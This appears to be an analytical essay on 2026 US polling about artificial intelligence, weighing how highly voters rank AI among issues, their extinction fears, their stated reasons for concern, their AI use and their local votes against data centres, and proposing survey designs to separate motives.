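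Asking voters whether an issue is "important" doesn't measure how they rank it against other issues. Harbath reports in *Artificial Intelligence Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection* that 81 per cent of American voters think it essential or important for presidential candidates in 2028 to have a clear plan for AI. Respondents could give that answer without having to choose between a plan for AI and a plan for anything else.

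### AI among the country's problems

Gallup asks its open question of about 1,200 adults by telephone every month, and people can give more than one answer. In April, August and September 2026, 1 per cent named technology, and in the other six months from January, less than half a per cent did (Gallup 2026 and its later table). The August and September readings might be the start of a rise, but because of rounding, a change from 0.4 to 0.6 per cent would be reported as a change from "less than half a per cent" to 1. With Gallup's sample size and weighting, the margin of error on a share of 1 per cent is about 0.8 points, so the poll could easily miss a doubling of the true figure, though not a jump to 5 per cent.

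Gallup may have counted some people who are worried about AI in other categories. For example, it could have put the answer "AI is taking all the jobs" under unemployment, which 1 per cent named in September. Even if all of those people had AI in mind, the total worried about AI would be only about 2 per cent, plus any whose answers Gallup included in the 5 per cent of miscellaneous problems.

The September poll also came a little early to measure the response to that month's warnings. Gallup began interviewing on 1 September, and in the two previous years it had finished by the 16th, the date by which the heads of the biggest AI companies had called for a slowdown. Later polls show at least that AI did not displace older worries. In early October, a record share of Americans called inflation their most important issue, according to YouGov's *Inflation hits a new high as Americans’ top issue*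 (2026). On election day, about four in ten voters named the economy as the top issue and three in ten the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), leaving about three in ten for all other issues.

Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds* reports that AI was a bigger election issue than guns, climate change or abortion in polling by Blue Rose Research. This can be consistent with Gallup's result, because none of those three subjects got more than 1 per cent in Gallup's September poll. AI could overtake all of them and still be the main concern of very few people.

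### Expecting extinction but ranking other issues higher

The magazine *The Argument* polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026 about both the risk of extinction from AI and their top issues. Jain reports that 27 per cent thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, and 6 per cent put AI among their two top issues. Twenty-five per cent thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two.

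By subtraction, only about 2 per cent of voters both expected extinction and made AI a priority. About 7 per cent of those who expected extinction (2 out of 27) made AI a priority, compared with between 5 and 6 per cent of everybody else (4 out of 73). Because the published figures are rounded, the 7 per cent could be anything from 4 to 11. Either way, people who expected AI to wipe out humanity were hardly more likely than others to treat it as a priority. About two thirds of the voters who made AI a priority didn't think extinction likely, so they presumably had other reasons, such as jobs.

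The 25 per cent includes anyone who ranks AI third after prices and health care, so the headline on Jain's article goes too far in saying that they "don't care". Still, it is odd to expect the end of humanity and rank it third, and there are at least three ways to explain it.

Some respondents may have clicked "likely" without much thought, which could explain why the poll found little connection between respondents' answers and their priorities. But careless clicking is unlikely to account for the whole 27 per cent. Even if a tenth of the sample had clicked "likely" without reading the question, about a fifth of the rest would still have chosen it.

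Jain and a colleague, Kobe Yank-Jacobs, think that people mean what they say but that the danger will stay theoretical until they see AI's effects in their own lives. They point out that voters oppose banning automation in most industries but not in software engineering or manufacturing, where workers are already most exposed to AI. Similarly, 43 per cent of Travis M.'s participants were more concerned about AI's effect on society than on their own life, while only 2.4 per cent said the reverse. Extinction would affect both, so this explanation works best if people imagine it happening long after their death. Rethink Priorities (2023) found that far fewer people thought extinction likely within the next ten years than within the next 50.

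If Jain is right, concern about AI could become a political priority very quickly after a disaster. Jain compares AI with abortion. Polls had shown that ending the constitutional right to abortion was unpopular, but they hadn't shown how badly it would hurt Republicans once the Supreme Court did it in 2022.

People may also leave AI off a list of political issues because they doubt politicians can do anything about it. Daniller and colleagues found that 51 per cent of adults agreed with neither party on AI policy. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis* (2026) found that 79 per cent worried that the government had no plan for industries that AI displaces. But people can worry that there is no plan without believing that no plan could work, and the 81 per cent who want one from presidential candidates seem to think one could. The explanation is also less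 convincing for Gallup's poll, because Gallup asks for the country's most important problem, whether or not anyone can solve it, and people who felt helpless about AI could still have named it.

A pollster could tell the three explanations apart with a few follow-up questions to the people who expect extinction.

| Follow-up | If the answers were careless | If the danger feels remote | If politics seems useless |
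|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the same people again a month later | Many change their answer | Most repeat it | Most repeat it |
| Ask when extinction might happen | The date has no bearing on AI's rank | People who expect it soon rank AI higher | The date has little bearing on AI's rank |
| Tell a random half about a law that experts expect to work | No effect on AI's rank | Little effect | AI ranks higher among those told |

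Each explanation probably fits some people. On present evidence, remoteness seems the most likely main reason, because it explains the low figures for both Gallup's question and *The Argument*'s. Carelessness would also explain them, and only repeated interviews could rule it out.

### Reasons in people's own words

Pollsters can also name AI as the subject and let people say what worries them about it. In June 2025, Kennedy and colleagues asked Americans to rate AI's risks for society and then explain their rating. Pew Research Center's *Americans on the risks, benefits of AI* reports that 57 per cent rated the risks as high or very high, and groups their main reasons. The right-hand column converts the shares to percentages of all adults.

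| Main reason for rating the risks high | Of those who did | Of all adults |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of human abilities and connections | 27% | 15% |
| Harm to accurate information | 18% | 10% |
| Doubts about people's ability to control AI | 17% | 10% |
| Crime and other malicious use | 11% | 6% |

About one adult in ten therefore gave control as their main reason. In the same month, 43 per cent told YouGov they were concerned that AI could end the human race. Someone can fear extinction and still give another reason first, but the gap suggests that extinction wasn't the first thing that came to mind for most of the 43 per cent.

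Even the one in ten includes people with more ordinary fears. One man, whom Pew quotes as an example, wrote that society "will be too slow to regulate and control AI". He was complaining about slow lawmakers and may never have thought about an AI system resisting its operators. The share who had that danger in mind must be smaller, perhaps much smaller.

Job losses are not among the four reasons Pew discusses, although 64 per cent of Americans had told Pew in August 2024 that AI would lead to fewer jobs. People may think job losses are likely but not the worst thing about AI, or they may have taken "society" to mean something other than the economy.

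Open answers can also reveal worries that a pollster didn't think of. The most common reason people gave in Pew's survey was that AI makes people lazy or less able to think, and weakens their ties to one another. Travis M.'s list of 16 problems included romantic relationships with AI but not people losing the ability to think for themselves, even though the researchers had searched the internet for common concerns. Their participants therefore had no way to report that worry.

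Repeating Pew's question would be a good way to study how people respond to safety news. If the share who mention control rose from 17 to 30 per cent after a year of stories about rogue AI agents, it would be hard to attribute the rise to a leading question. Researchers would have to sort the new answers by the old rules, though, because moving complaints about slow regulation into a separate group would lower the share even if people gave the same answers.

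### Using AI and voting against data centres

Behaviour is often harder to interpret than a poll answer, though it seems to avoid the problems of asking questions. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share of Americans who told the Quinnipiac University Poll that they used AI to research topics rose from 37 to 51 per cent. The share using it to analyse data rose from 17 to 27 per cent, and the share who said they never used AI tools fell from 33 to 27 per cent. Over the same period, the share expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44 to 55 per cent.

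In 2026, at least about a quarter of adults used AI while expecting it to do more harm than good. Sixty-nine per cent used it for at least one purpose and 55 per cent expected more harm than good, so at least 69 + 55 − 100 = 24 per cent must have done both. The 2025 figures didn't require any overlap.

Those people may still be sincere. An office worker may use a chatbot because her employer expects it, and giving it up would do nothing to prevent mass unemployment or human extinction. Her use of AI is evidence that she finds it convenient or necessary, but only weak evidence of how dangerous she thinks it is.

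Wide use of AI could still make the subject feel less remote. In Axios' *Youth poll* (2026), 27 per cent of Americans aged 18 to 34 believed that they or someone they knew had lost a job because an employer replaced them with AI. Axios notes that the real share is probably smaller. But if AI ranks low among people's priorities because it feels remote, it should rise first among those who hold this belief, whether or not they are right.

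The clearest public action against the AI industry in 2026 was voting against data centres. On 3 November, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres and sided against the industry in nearly all of them, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) reports that the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota.

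These decisions are weak evidence about fear of AI itself, though they had real consequences. Opponents campaigned on electricity bills, water use and air pollution. A voter who uses a chatbot every day and doesn't worry about rogue AI could easily vote against a noisy data centre nearby that uses a lot of water. Someone terrified of AI may have voted the same way, but stopping a data centre in one town mostly means that the company builds it in another.

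Suppose that voters would reject a data centre 90 per cent of the time in towns where many people fear runaway AI, and 85 per cent of the time in towns where people care only about their bills. A rejection is then only 1.06 times as likely in the fearful towns, so it tells a researcher almost nothing about why people voted that way. The 41 places were also not a random sample, since local measures tend to reach the ballot where people are already angry. Opposition is common elsewhere too. Opinion Today (2026) cites a Gallup finding that seven in ten Americans oppose building AI data centres in their area, but they too could be worried about either AI or their bills. To separate the motives, a pollster could ask a random half of respondents about an AI data centre and the other half about a factory that uses as much power and water. Any extra opposition to the data centre would be due to AI,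 or at least to the companies behind it.

Votes for candidates are even harder to connect with AI. In July, Daniller and colleagues found that 42 per cent of registered voters regarded their vote for Congress as a vote against Donald Trump and 22 per cent as a vote for him, which limits how much the vote can reflect any single policy. Petitions and donations are more specific, provided researchers count actual signatures and payments rather than promises. In the experiment by Battiston and colleagues, few of the people who said they would sign a petition on AI did.

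Researchers could learn more by matching people's survey answers about AI, with their permission, to their behaviour, such as signing a petition for safety rules or donating to a group that campaigns for them. They would need to interview people before an incident as well as after it. Otherwise, a surge in signatures could come from people who had been worried for years but hadn't had a petition to sign.
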